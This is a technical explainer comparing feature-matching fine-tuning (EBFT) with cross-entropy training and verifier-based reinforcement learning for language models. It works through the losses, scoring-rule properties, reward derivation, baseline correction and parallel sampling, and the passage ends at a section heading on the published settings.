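# Feature matching as an alternative to cross-entropy and reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models

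## What supervised fine-tuning and verifier rewards optimise

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to get a base model, then fine-tune it by training it further on far less data so that it answers questions, writes working code or translates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate reference answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model produce its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check.

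Feature matching is a newer alternative to SFT and RLVR. It compares the model's own answers with reference answers using the internal activations of a frozen network, and it needs reference text but no verifier. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a practical method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), and proposed it as a remedy for particular weaknesses of SFT and RLVR. Its value depends first on how real those weaknesses are.

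### Cross-entropy on reference text

Write c for the context, meaning the text the model starts from, and y for the reference completion that follows it, with tokens y₁ to y_T. The cross-entropy of the model p_θ on this pair is

CE = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

If the model gives the three tokens of a short completion probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the cross-entropy is their average, 1.07. Researchers often report the exponential of this number, called the perplexity. Here it is 2.9, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

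SFT minimises cross-entropy over a set of reference completions. Averaged over the true distribution of text, cross-entropy equals the entropy of that distribution plus the model's divergence from it, so it is lowest when the model matches the distribution. Every token contributes to the loss, which makes the training signal dense. The reference tokens are all known in advance, so the model can process every position of a completion in parallel.

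That convenience comes from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones.

### When the model continues its own text

When the model is in use, it has no reference text to predict from, so it samples a token, appends it to the context and predicts the next token from the result. For example, if it misnames a variable in line two of a function, it must predict line three from a context that rarely appears in a corpus of working programs. That prediction is likely to be worse, which makes another error more likely. The EBFT companion post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), acknowledges that a model at the exact minimum of cross-entropy would not have this problem, but real models always have some residual error.

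Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the drift using the entropy of each prediction, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. If generated text had the same distribution as real text, the average entropy of the k-th generated word would stay flat as k grows. They started each model from passages of real text, drew more than 500 continuations and computed the entropy at every position.

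It rose in all four models tested. In perplexity units, GPT-2's rose from 23.7 on real text to 61.2 by the 700th generated word. The smallest rise, from 28.1 to 34.7, was in a Transformer trained on news text.

They also showed that low cross-entropy cannot rule this out. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at each word, it has a 1-in-T chance of switching permanently to random words. On reference text of length T, this flaw raises cross-entropy by only about 1/T per word, which is hardly noticeable when T is 700. Yet about 63% of the texts of that length that the model generates will switch to random words at some point.

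These were 2019 models, and greater scale might have fixed the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on models from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, and the entropy still rose. Their fitted exponents imply that making a model ten times larger reduces the excess entropy by only about a tenth on prose and by about half on code. Their explanation is that text contains many rare items, which a model has seen only about once in training, and that generating one of them disrupts what follows.

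The same study complicates the case against SFT. Instruction tuning lowered entropy, leaving the largest tuned models with too little, and their cross-entropy on human text got worse. The mismatch is persistent in base models, but fine-tuning can reverse its direction. Entropy is also a single number, so a model could have the right amount and still write the wrong things.

### Policy gradients

An obvious response is to train on the model's own samples, or rollouts. The difficulty is that sampling is a discrete step, and one cannot differentiate through it to ask how a small change in the weights would have changed the text. Policy-gradient methods get round this. For a context c, the procedure is:

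1. Sample n completions ŷ₁ to ŷₙ from the model.
2. Give each one a score r.
3. Subtract a baseline b, typically the average score of the other samples.
4. Change the weights so as to raise the log-probability of completions that beat the baseline and lower that of the rest.

The update follows (1/n) Σⱼ (rⱼ − bⱼ) ∇ log p_θ(ŷⱼ | c), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. On average, this equals the gradient of the expected score, even when the score comes from a program that can't be differentiated. A baseline that does not depend on the completion it adjusts reduces the noise without changing that average. This estimator is called REINFORCE, and EBFT also uses it, with a different score.

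### RLVR and GRPO

In RLVR the score comes from a checker: did the program pass its tests, did the final number match? The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trained a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same question. From each score it subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of a passing program gets a weight of +1.73 and each token of a failing one −0.58. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and usually penalises distance from a reference model. (The original paper scored answers with a learned reward model; the pairing with automatic checkers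 became standard later.)

Two requirements follow, and the first is a checker. The Mellum 2 developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous programmatic check (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Much text has no such check. Developers now also train on tasks that a judge model scores against a rubric, though somebody still has to write the rubric and pay for the judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that such training is robust to errors in the scores.

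The other requirement is that the model sometimes succeeds. When all samples in a group fail, every score equals the mean and the model does not change. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with the toy task of producing one particular film quotation. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. They also found that training with a denser score, which gave credit for partial resemblance, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. A score computed from a reference text can also give partial credit.

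### One prompt, three acceptable answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. Answer A calls the built-in `max` function, answer B sorts the list and takes the last item, and answer C loops through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. All three are correct. Suppose 60% of reference answers to such prompts are type A, 30% are type B and 10% are type C. The table compares three imaginary models, with cross-entropy computed over whole completions.

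| Model | A | B | C | Wrong code | Expected RLVR reward | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the references | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Nearly always A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| Right mix, some errors | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

RLVR scores the first and second models equally because its objective is the total probability of correct answers, regardless of how the model divides that probability among them. If training shifts probability towards answer A, the reward does not correct the shift, though a penalty for diverging from the starting model may slow it. Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness. It ranks the third model well above the second, although the third writes broken code one time in ten.

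If the reference for this prompt is A, a single SFT update raises the probability of A at the expense of B and C, even though they are also correct. The model's probabilities come to match the reference mix only over many similar prompts. RLVR gives a sampled B the same credit as a sampled A. Like cross-entropy, the feature-matching loss targets the reference mix, but its score is computed from whole sampled answers.

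### Scores for several samples, and for translations

Evaluations of these methods often draw more than one answer per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. If each sample solves a given problem with probability q, the chance that at least one of k samples solves it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 16 the first scores close to 100% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k therefore rewards keeping some chance of success on many problems. It does not measure variety among correct answers to the same problem, and the first two models in the table would both score 100% at every k.

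Best-of-k is the counterpart for graded scores. It takes the highest score among k samples for each item, then averages these scores over all items. Identifying the highest-scoring sample requires the reference, so a user without one could not obtain the same result. Jelassi and colleagues report both measures for k of 1, 4 and 16, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely than they are under the model's raw probabilities. They also report results for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

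BLEU counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. A good paraphrase of the reference can therefore score badly. COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It predicts how a human would rate a translation from the source, the translation and the reference. Jelassi and colleagues rewarded their RLVR model for passing all unit tests in coding and for its BLEU score in translation, so the translation reward measures similarity to a reference rather than correctness.

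### How developers combine the two methods

Most developers use both SFT and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation as the "standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. Two other reports also put SFT first, but the order of the later stages varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places distillation before reinforcement learning, while *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final round of distillation that merges the skills of twelve specialist teachers into one model.

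How much reinforcement learning adds after SFT is not fully settled. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied the source of such gains using arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve by working forwards or backwards. After SFT on forward solutions alone, GRPO on harder puzzles levelled off at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 50% after SFT on backward solutions alone. When the SFT data mixed the two, accuracy reached 95% or more, mostly because the model learned which strategy suits which puzzle. The researchers saw no new strategy emerge. This suggests that the strategies a model retains from its reference data limit how much it can later improve by training against a checker.

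*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, November 2026) isolated the added value of RL more strictly, using synthetic tasks in diagnosing failed training runs and a program that awards partial credit. On the hard test set, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the mean score from 0.309 to 0.828, and 60 steps of GRPO after that raised it to 0.830. The gain from adding GRPO was 0.22 points out of 100 on task types singled out in advance, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and 0.33 points on tasks with altered surface forms, with an interval just above zero. GRPO without demonstrations reached only 0.325.

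Their explanation is the equal-scores problem again. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that SFT had not fully solved, three samples from the SFT model earned identical scores, which gives a group-relative method little to learn from. This is plausible, but the setting favoured SFT: the demonstrations were perfect answers from the task generator, the model had 3 billion parameters, and there was one short training run. The result therefore does not show that RLVR adds little in general. Even so, it shows that RLVR's gains over an untouched base model can be ones that training on demonstrations would also have produced, so a comparison with SFT on the same data is more informative.

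Distillation avoids the equal-scores problem because the teacher's targets differ from token to token even when every answer fails. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), GRPO raised the AIME 2025 mathematics score from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, while distillation, starting from the same checkpoint, reached 92.0 within 30 steps. The difference is small, but the example shows that a dense signal on a model's own samples is already in use without feature matching. However, distillation requires a teacher worth copying, while feature matching needs only reference text.

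## The feature-matching loss and what minimising it guarantees

A feature map φ turns a context and a completion into a list of numbers, called features. In EBFT these are activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, a few thousand in all. For a context c, let m(c) be the mean feature vector of the completions that the model samples, and let μ(c) be the mean feature vector of completions from the reference distribution. The feature-matching loss is

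L_FM = average over contexts of ‖m(c) − μ(c)‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of the entries. The loss is zero when the two means agree for every context, and Jelassi and colleagues call a model with zero loss feature-calibrated.

The feature-matching loss compares groups of completions. A sampled program can differ from the reference in every line without increasing the loss, as long as the samples have the right features on average.

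### Training with one reference per context

The mean μ(c) covers every completion that the reference distribution could have supplied, but a training set usually contains only one per context. Jelassi and colleagues therefore work with a conditional loss, which replaces the unknown mean with the features of the one available reference y:

L_CFM = average over pairs (c, y) of ‖m(c) − φ(c, y)‖².

To see how the two losses are related, fix a context and write m − φ(y) as (m − μ) + (μ − φ(y)). Squaring gives

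‖m − φ(y)‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + 2(m − μ)·(μ − φ(y)) + ‖μ − φ(y)‖².

Now average over the possible references. The middle term vanishes, because φ(y) averages to μ. The last term becomes the variance of the reference features around their own mean. Call its average over contexts V. Then

L_CFM = L_FM + V.

(The EBFT paper's formula for this variance omits the square, evidently by mistake.) V does not depend on the model's weights, so the two losses have the same gradient, and an update based on single references is correct on average.

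As in SFT, training on each pair moves the model towards one reference, and these updates balance at μ(c) only over many pairs with similar contexts. So if a prompt occurs only once in the training set and the model trains on it repeatedly, the model can lower the loss by fitting that one answer.

Cross-entropy splits in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe a family of losses that split into a divergence, which depends on the model, and an entropy, which does not. Here, V is the entropy. Since V is usually unknown, a single value of the conditional loss does not show how far a model is from perfect. Two models' losses can still be compared if the data, features and completion length are the same, because V cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

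### Why the loss rises with completion length

Jelassi and colleagues found that, after SFT on coding data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's conditional loss rises as completions get longer. They call this "a genuine calibration failure" on their project page and in their blog post. In the paper, they more cautiously attribute part of the rise to SFT and part to V, which grows with length even for a perfect model.

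For example, suppose a single feature is +1 or −1, such as whether the text is currently inside a comment, and each new token flips it with probability 0.1. Its current value predicts its next value fairly well, but is a poor guide to its value eight tokens later. Its expected value after G tokens is ±0.8^G, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.64^G. This is 0.36 after one token, 0.59 after two, 0.83 after four and 0.97 after eight. A perfect model's conditional loss would follow exactly this curve.

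Jelassi and colleagues prove the general result that V never falls as completions lengthen. They assume that contexts are random prefixes of long texts, so that a context plus its completion has the same distribution as a context. The average squared size of the features is then the same at every length, but the part of the features that the context makes predictable shrinks, because a longer text can continue in more ways. V cannot exceed the variance of the features across all texts, which is the value it would have if the context gave no information.

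Measuring V directly would require several references for each context, but comparing models gives a partial answer without them. L_FM cannot be negative, so SFT's own error at a given length is at least the gap between its curve and any lower curve. The EBFT curve is lower at every length measured, so some of SFT's loss is a real mismatch with the references.

Whether the mismatch grows with length is less clear. According to the paper, EBFT's advantage grows as completions get longer, but the project page describes it as larger near the eight-token length used in training.

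### A one-token example

Suppose that a completion is a single token, that the vocabulary consists of A, B and C, and that the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Give each token a one-hot feature vector, meaning one with a 1 in the token's own position and 0 elsewhere: A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The mean features are then simply the probabilities. For a model with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05,

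L_FM = 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065.

The variance V is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, so the conditional loss is 0.605. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.54.

The corresponding quantity for cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the references to the model:

KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105.

Adding the references' entropy of 0.898 gives a cross-entropy of 1.003.

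The feature-matching loss depends on the differences between probabilities, so it penalises overestimating a token's probability by 0.1 as much as underestimating it by 0.1. KL divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities and penalises underestimates more heavily. The table adds three models to the one above.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Error | Feature-matching loss | KL divergence |
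|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | A too high, B and C too low | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | The same errors with signs reversed | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| 0.65, 0.35, 0 | C never produced | 0.015 | infinite |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | C produced twice as often as it should be | 0.015 | 0.038 |

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but cross-entropy heavily penalises it for giving a token that the references use a probability close to zero. One-hot feature matching barely penalises this. If the references use a token once in a thousand times, dropping it altogether adds about one millionth to the loss.

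In this one-token case, the conditional loss is the Brier score, a 1950 measure that weather forecasters use to grade probability forecasts. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) already used it as a training loss for language models. That paper also cites a result that explains why EBFT needs samples. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the reference, while every other sensible score for probability forecasts also depends on how the model distributed the remaining probability. For one token, a program can sum over the whole vocabulary. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so the 2024 work scored one token at a time, as *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) explains. EBFT scores several tokens together and estimates the sum by sampling.

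### What richer features change

One-hot features make any two different answers equally far apart. In the earlier example with three correct answers, cross-entropy favoured the model that wrote broken code a tenth of the time over the one that nearly always gave answer A. One-hot features over whole answers lead to the same ranking, with losses of 0.015 and 0.237 respectively. (This assumes that the broken code is always the same program.)

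Shrinking the feature vectors of the three correct answers to a tenth of their length puts them close together and leaves the broken program far from all of them. The loss becomes 0.010 for the model that writes broken code and 0.002 for the model that nearly always gives A, so the ranking reverses.

Shared features also increase the loss from errors spread over many different outputs. Suppose the model produces broken programs with a total probability of 0.1, split evenly among 1,000 different programs. The one-hot features of those programs add only 1,000 × 0.0001² = 0.00001 to the loss. If all 1,000 programs share a feature, their probabilities are added before squaring, so that feature contributes 0.1² = 0.01.

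This is the main argument for matching features instead of tokens. It depends on whether a frozen network's activations place working programs near one another and broken ones further away, which is an empirical question.

### Is the loss a strictly proper scoring rule?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score behind cross-entropy are both strictly proper. A model that reaches the minimum expected penalty under either must therefore match the reference distribution.

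Jelassi and colleagues say that the feature-matching loss is also strictly proper if the feature map is "rich enough that matching feature moments implies matching distributions". They write that a model then cannot reach the minimum by matching some statistics while diverging elsewhere. This is correct, but the condition assumes most of what one would want to show. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) proved in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* that a squared distance between mean features is always proper, and strictly proper exactly when no two different distributions have the same mean features.

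A feature map can easily fail this test. Suppose the task is again to return the largest number in a list. Half the reference programs sort the list in ascending order and take the last item, and the other half sort in descending order and take the first. One feature records whether the sort is ascending, and another records whether the program takes the last item. Both average 0.5. A model that sorts in ascending order and takes the first item half the time, and sorts in descending order and takes the last item the other half, has the same averages. Its loss is therefore zero, yet all its programs return the smallest number. Adding a third feature that records the combination would make the loss nonzero. Some kernel methods match such combinations in addition to the means.

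Real activations contain far more than two features, and many of them surely record combinations. These features still cannot distinguish all distributions. A distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 149,999 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. Matching the mean of each feature imposes one linear equation on these probabilities, so matching 5,000 features leaves at least 144,999 dimensions along which the probabilities can shift without changing the loss.

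The coding experiments sampled completions of eight tokens, rather than the single token considered above. About 2.6 × 10⁴¹ completions of that length are possible, but there are still only a few thousand equations per context.

Carathéodory's theorem implies that a mixture of at most 5,001 completions can reproduce any mean of 5,000 features exactly. A model could therefore reach zero loss while writing at most 5,001 of the completions that the references allow for each context. That may be more variety than most prompts need, but the loss would not determine which completions the model writes.

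Steinwart and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, if a feature map gives the same mean to even one pair of different distributions, then close to every distribution there is a pair it cannot tell apart. A feature map that gives every distribution a different mean makes the loss strictly proper. But when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as there are for text of unlimited length, even a strictly proper loss of this type can be almost zero for two distributions that have no outcome in common.

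Jelassi and colleagues "hypothesize" that their features come close to meeting the condition, but they do not claim to have met it. If the hypothesis is meant to cover all possible distributions, the counting argument rules it out by an enormous margin.

A narrower version is more plausible. Strict propriety is relative to a class of distributions, and a language model cannot produce every distribution over text. Its weights are the same for all contexts, so it has to satisfy the equations for millions of contexts at once. Two realistic models may be unable to have the same means in all those contexts without producing nearly the same text. One could test this directly by searching for models that have the same mean features but produce different text.

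### What a low loss still guarantees

A loss that is proper but not strictly proper is still useful, because no other distribution has a lower loss than the reference distribution. Forecasters already use scores of this kind. One of Waghmare and Ziegel's examples is the variogram score, which compares differences between quantities, such as temperatures at several places, so it does not change if a forecast is too high by the same amount everywhere.

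Jelassi and colleagues also describe a variant that puts more weight on similarity to the reference and less on diversity among the samples, so it is no longer a proper scoring rule. In the one-token example, the unmodified loss is minimised at the reference mix of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the weight of the diversity term moves the optimum to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so token C disappears.

A low loss also limits the model's error on any weighted sum of the features. Suppose that some weighted sum equals 1 for programs that call an undefined function and 0 for all others. If the loss is zero, the model calls undefined functions exactly as often as the references do. If the loss for a context is 0.01 and the vector of weights has length 1, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1, the square root of the loss. In the sorting example, no weighted sum of the two features separates correct programs from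 incorrect ones, so the guarantee does not cover correctness.

A model that always gives the same answer cannot reach zero loss if the references have varied features. Jelassi and colleagues scale each layer's activations to length 1, and the average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so no single answer's features can match it. In the one-token example, always choosing A gives a loss of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Zero loss therefore rules out complete collapse onto one answer, but not a partial loss of variety.

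Some EBFT runs add a small multiple of cross-entropy to the feature-matching loss. With exact averages, the reference distribution minimises both losses and is the only minimiser of cross-entropy, so the combined loss is strictly proper whatever the features are. The feature-matching loss alone generally has other minimisers too, although Jelassi and colleagues describe the two losses in their blog post as having the same minimiser.

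All these guarantees concern the plain loss. The reported EBFT runs also whiten the features, so they minimise a modified loss that approximates a chi-squared divergence.

Strict propriety also doesn't explain why one training loss works better than another. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, yet models trained on it still drift. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The practical case for feature matching is therefore that it may rank imperfect models in a more useful order.

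### Why the method is called energy-based

An energy-based model gives each possible output a number, its energy, and makes the output's probability proportional to exp(−energy), so lower energy means higher probability. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes a common variant that starts from an existing distribution and multiplies each probability by exp(−energy). Yilun Du is also one of the EBFT researchers.

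Feature matching produces a model of this form if one adds a penalty for moving away from a base model q. For each context, the problem is to find the distribution ρ that minimises

‖mean features of ρ − μ‖² + (1/β) KL(ρ‖q),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each completion's probability to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

ρ(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−χ·φ(y)), with χ = 2β(mean features of ρ − μ).

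The optimum is thus the base model with its probabilities reweighted, known as an exponential tilt. The energy is χ·φ(y), a weighted sum of the completion's features. The vector χ points in the direction in which the new model's feature mean still exceeds the reference mean, and completions with more of those features lose probability.

In the one-token example, suppose the base is the model with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and β is 5. Solving the equations gives χ ≈ (0.49, −0.30, −0.19). The reweighting multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by about 0.61, 1.35 and 1.21. Rescaled to sum to one, they become about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08. This is most of the way to the reference mix of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weaker penalty would bring them closer.

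Jelassi and colleagues also prove that, among all vectors up to a certain length, χ is the one whose reweighted model gives the reference completions the highest average log-probability. Feature matching with the penalty therefore amounts to a restricted form of cross-entropy training, in which the only permitted change is to reweight the base model according to its features.

They also connect the result to Braverman and colleagues, who corrected the drift in entropy with a similar reweighting based on a single statistic, the model's log-probability. EBFT applies the idea to thousands of statistics at once. The exponential form comes from using KL divergence to measure distance from the base model. Dai and Du show that other divergences lead to different formulas, including power laws.

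The penalty would also remove the ambiguity left by the missing equations. Many distributions can have the same mean features, but only one of them is closest to the base model in KL divergence. As the penalty weakens toward zero, the optimum approaches that distribution, provided that the base model can match the means.

However, the penalty was zero in the EBFT experiments. Training updates the model's weights directly, without computing χ or an energy. Without a penalty, the starting point and the path of training determine which of the many minimising distributions the model approaches. The runs used a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and at most two passes over the data, which may have kept the model near its starting point much as a penalty would, though the tilt formula does not establish this.

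## How one training step samples, scores and updates

An EBFT training step starts from a context and one reference completion. In the Microsoft talk *New fine-tuning of language models*, Lara and Domingo-Enrich use the context "The kids were excited because" and the reference "it was the last day of school". The model's samples might mention the start of the summer break, a visiting circus or good weather. A frozen feature network turns the reference and each sample into a feature vector, and the training code computes each sample's reward from these vectors for the policy-gradient update.

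None of the three samples repeats the reference, so a checker that required an exact match would fail them all and the model would learn nothing. Comparing their feature vectors with the reference's can still rank them. The sample about the summer break is probably closest, though that depends on the feature network.

### From the loss to a reward

For one context and one reference y, the conditional loss is ‖m − φ(y)‖², where m is the mean feature vector over everything the model might write. Multiplying out the square gives

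m·m − 2m·φ(y) + φ(y)·φ(y).

The last term does not depend on the model's weights. The other two do, because m = Σ p_θ(ŷ | c) φ(ŷ), summed over all possible completions ŷ. The gradient of a probability p is p ∇log p, so the gradient of m is the average of φ(ŷ) ∇log p_θ(ŷ | c) over the model's own completions. In m·m the mean appears twice, so the product rule adds a factor of 2. Putting the pieces together,

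∇ loss = −average over ŷ of r(ŷ) ∇log p_θ(ŷ | c), where r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·m.

This is an ordinary policy gradient with r as the score. The exact m would require a sum over all possible completions, so EBFT estimates it from the other samples for the same context. With n samples, the reward of sample j is

r_j = 2φ(ŷ_j)·φ(y) − (2/(n−1)) Σ φ(ŷ_j)·φ(ŷ_j'), summed over all j' other than j.

Jelassi and colleagues call the two parts the alignment term and the diversity term. The alignment term is large when a sample's features resemble those of the reference. The diversity term lowers the reward of a sample that resembles the model's other samples. (Anyone implementing this from the paper should note that the main text's formula for the sampled gradient lacks the minus sign. The appendix has it.)

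The diversity term follows directly from squaring the mean, so it is not an optional bonus for variety. Without it, the model would score best by always writing the completion with the highest average similarity to the references.

Averaged over the possible references, the reward of a completion is 2φ(ŷ)·(μ − m), where μ is the reference mean. It is high for completions with features that the model produces too little of, and it falls to zero for every completion once m equals μ. If the model matches the references except for a small share of nonsense, the penalty for nonsense is proportional to that share, so the pressure to remove it weakens as it gets rarer. A unit test, by contrast, gives a failing program the same score however rarely the model writes it.

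### The one-token example again

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the references, and 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 under the model. With one-hot features, the average reward of a token is twice its reference probability minus twice its model probability. For A this is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4.

How often the model samples a token also affects how strongly an update pushes it. The last two columns of the table show the push on each token's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability.

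| Token | Reference | Model | Expected reward | Push from feature matching | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.4 | −0.104 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The feature-matching push on a token is its model probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward, here −0.27. The cross-entropy push is the reference probability minus the model probability. Both pushes lower A and raise B and C.

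Cross-entropy and feature matching differ when the model hardly ever produces a token that the references use. If the model's probabilities for A, B and C were 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001, cross-entropy would push C up by 0.099 and feature matching by about 0.0005. EBFT learns from samples, and a token with a probability of 0.001 will seldom be among them. Richer features reduce the problem, because rewarding a sample that resembles the missing completion may also make that completion more likely. Still, EBFT is better suited to adjusting what a model already does than to teaching it something it never does. The optional cross-entropy term helps because it trains directly on the reference tokens.

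The example also shows that the average reward is a poor measure of progress. It is zero both for a model that matches the references and for one that gives each token a probability of one third. A model with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, which are too evenly spread, has a higher average reward of 0.06. *EBFT Training*, the guide to a separate version of the method in the open-source toolkit Axolotl, lists a rising reward as a healthy sign. It also tracks the conditional loss, which is a safer measure.

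### Why the usual baseline is wrong here

The usual baseline for a sample's reward is the average reward of the other samples, as in the REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. A baseline must not depend on the sample whose reward it adjusts. This average meets that requirement when rewards come from unit tests, because each program is scored independently. In EBFT, the diversity term compares every sample with every other, so the average used for a sample ŷ_j depends on ŷ_j itself.

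With two samples, both rewards contain the same diversity term, −2φ(ŷ₁)·φ(ŷ₂), so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. With n samples, the usual baseline shrinks the term's average effect to (n−2)/(n−1) of its proper size, or two thirds for the four samples that EBFT uses. In the one-token example, training would then settle at probabilities of 0.725, 0.275 and 0 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the model would never produce token C.

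Jelassi and colleagues fix this by recomputing the other samples' rewards as if ŷ_j did not exist:

b_j = (1/(n−1)) Σ [2φ(ŷ_j')·φ(y) − (2/(n−2)) Σ φ(ŷ_j')·φ(ŷ_j'')].

The outer sum runs over every j' other than j, and the inner sum over every j'' other than j and j'. At least three samples are necessary, since with two the inner sum has no terms.

Suppose the reference is A and the four samples are A, A, A and B. Each A has a reward of 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, and B has a reward of 0. Subtracting the usual baseline gives +2/9 for each A and −2/3 for B, so the model would move further towards A, which it already overproduces. The corrected baselines are 2/3 for each A and 0 for B. These equal the rewards, so this reference causes no update. The model moves only when the reference is B or C, and then it moves away from A.

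The *EBFT Training* guide describes a leave-one-out option that uses the usual formula and allows as few as two samples. If the code matches this description, users get a weaker diversity term than they asked for.

The correction is exact only for unwhitened features. The reported runs whiten the features with a matrix estimated from the same four samples, which reintroduces some dependence on ŷ_j.

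### Sampling from many points in one text

Any prefix of a 1,024-token training text can serve as a context. Sampling from each prefix separately would mean processing the same opening tokens repeatedly, so EBFT samples from many prefixes in parallel. It does this with an attention mask, which determines which other tokens each token can draw on. The mask is similar to one from Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method that trained models to generate short passages of reasoning within a text.

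Jelassi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a text of 12 tokens, a stride of 4 and completions of 4 tokens. The stride is the distance between the starting points. This gives two contexts:

- Tokens 1–4, with tokens 5–8 as the reference completion.
- Tokens 1–8, with tokens 9–12 as the reference completion.

The completion sampled from the shorter context is a₁ to a₄, and the one sampled from the longer context is b₁ to b₄. Four calls to the model produce both completions.

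| Call | New input tokens | What they can see, besides themselves | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text tokens 1–8 | All earlier text tokens | a₁, b₁ |
| 2 | a₁, b₁ | a₁: text 1–4; b₁: text 1–8 | a₂, b₂ |
| 3 | a₂, b₂ | a₂: text 1–4 and a₁; b₂: text 1–8 and b₁ | a₃, b₃ |
| 4 | a₃, b₃ | a₃: text 1–4, a₁ and a₂; b₃: text 1–8, b₁ and b₂ | a₄, b₄ |

Tokens 5–8 are both the reference for the a completion and part of the context for the b completion. The mask must hide them from every a token, or the model would see the reference while generating the a completion. It also hides the a and b completions from each other. In the mask's matrix, an entry of 0 lets one token attend to another, and −∞ blocks it.

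The number of calls depends on completion length, not the number of contexts. With a stride of 8 and completions of 8 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens gives 127 contexts, from 8 to 1,016 tokens long. Processing them separately would involve 65,024 tokens, but the shared pass processes 1,016. Four samples per context make 508 rollouts and 4,064 sampled tokens, or about four for every token of the text. The feature network then processes the rollouts and references in one batch, with the same layout.

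According to *EBFT Training*, Axolotl's version uses only a fixed window of preceding text at each starting point, eight tokens by default, whereas the paper uses the whole prefix. This matters when comparing results, because eight tokens are often too few to tell what a program is meant to do.

### The settings behind the published results

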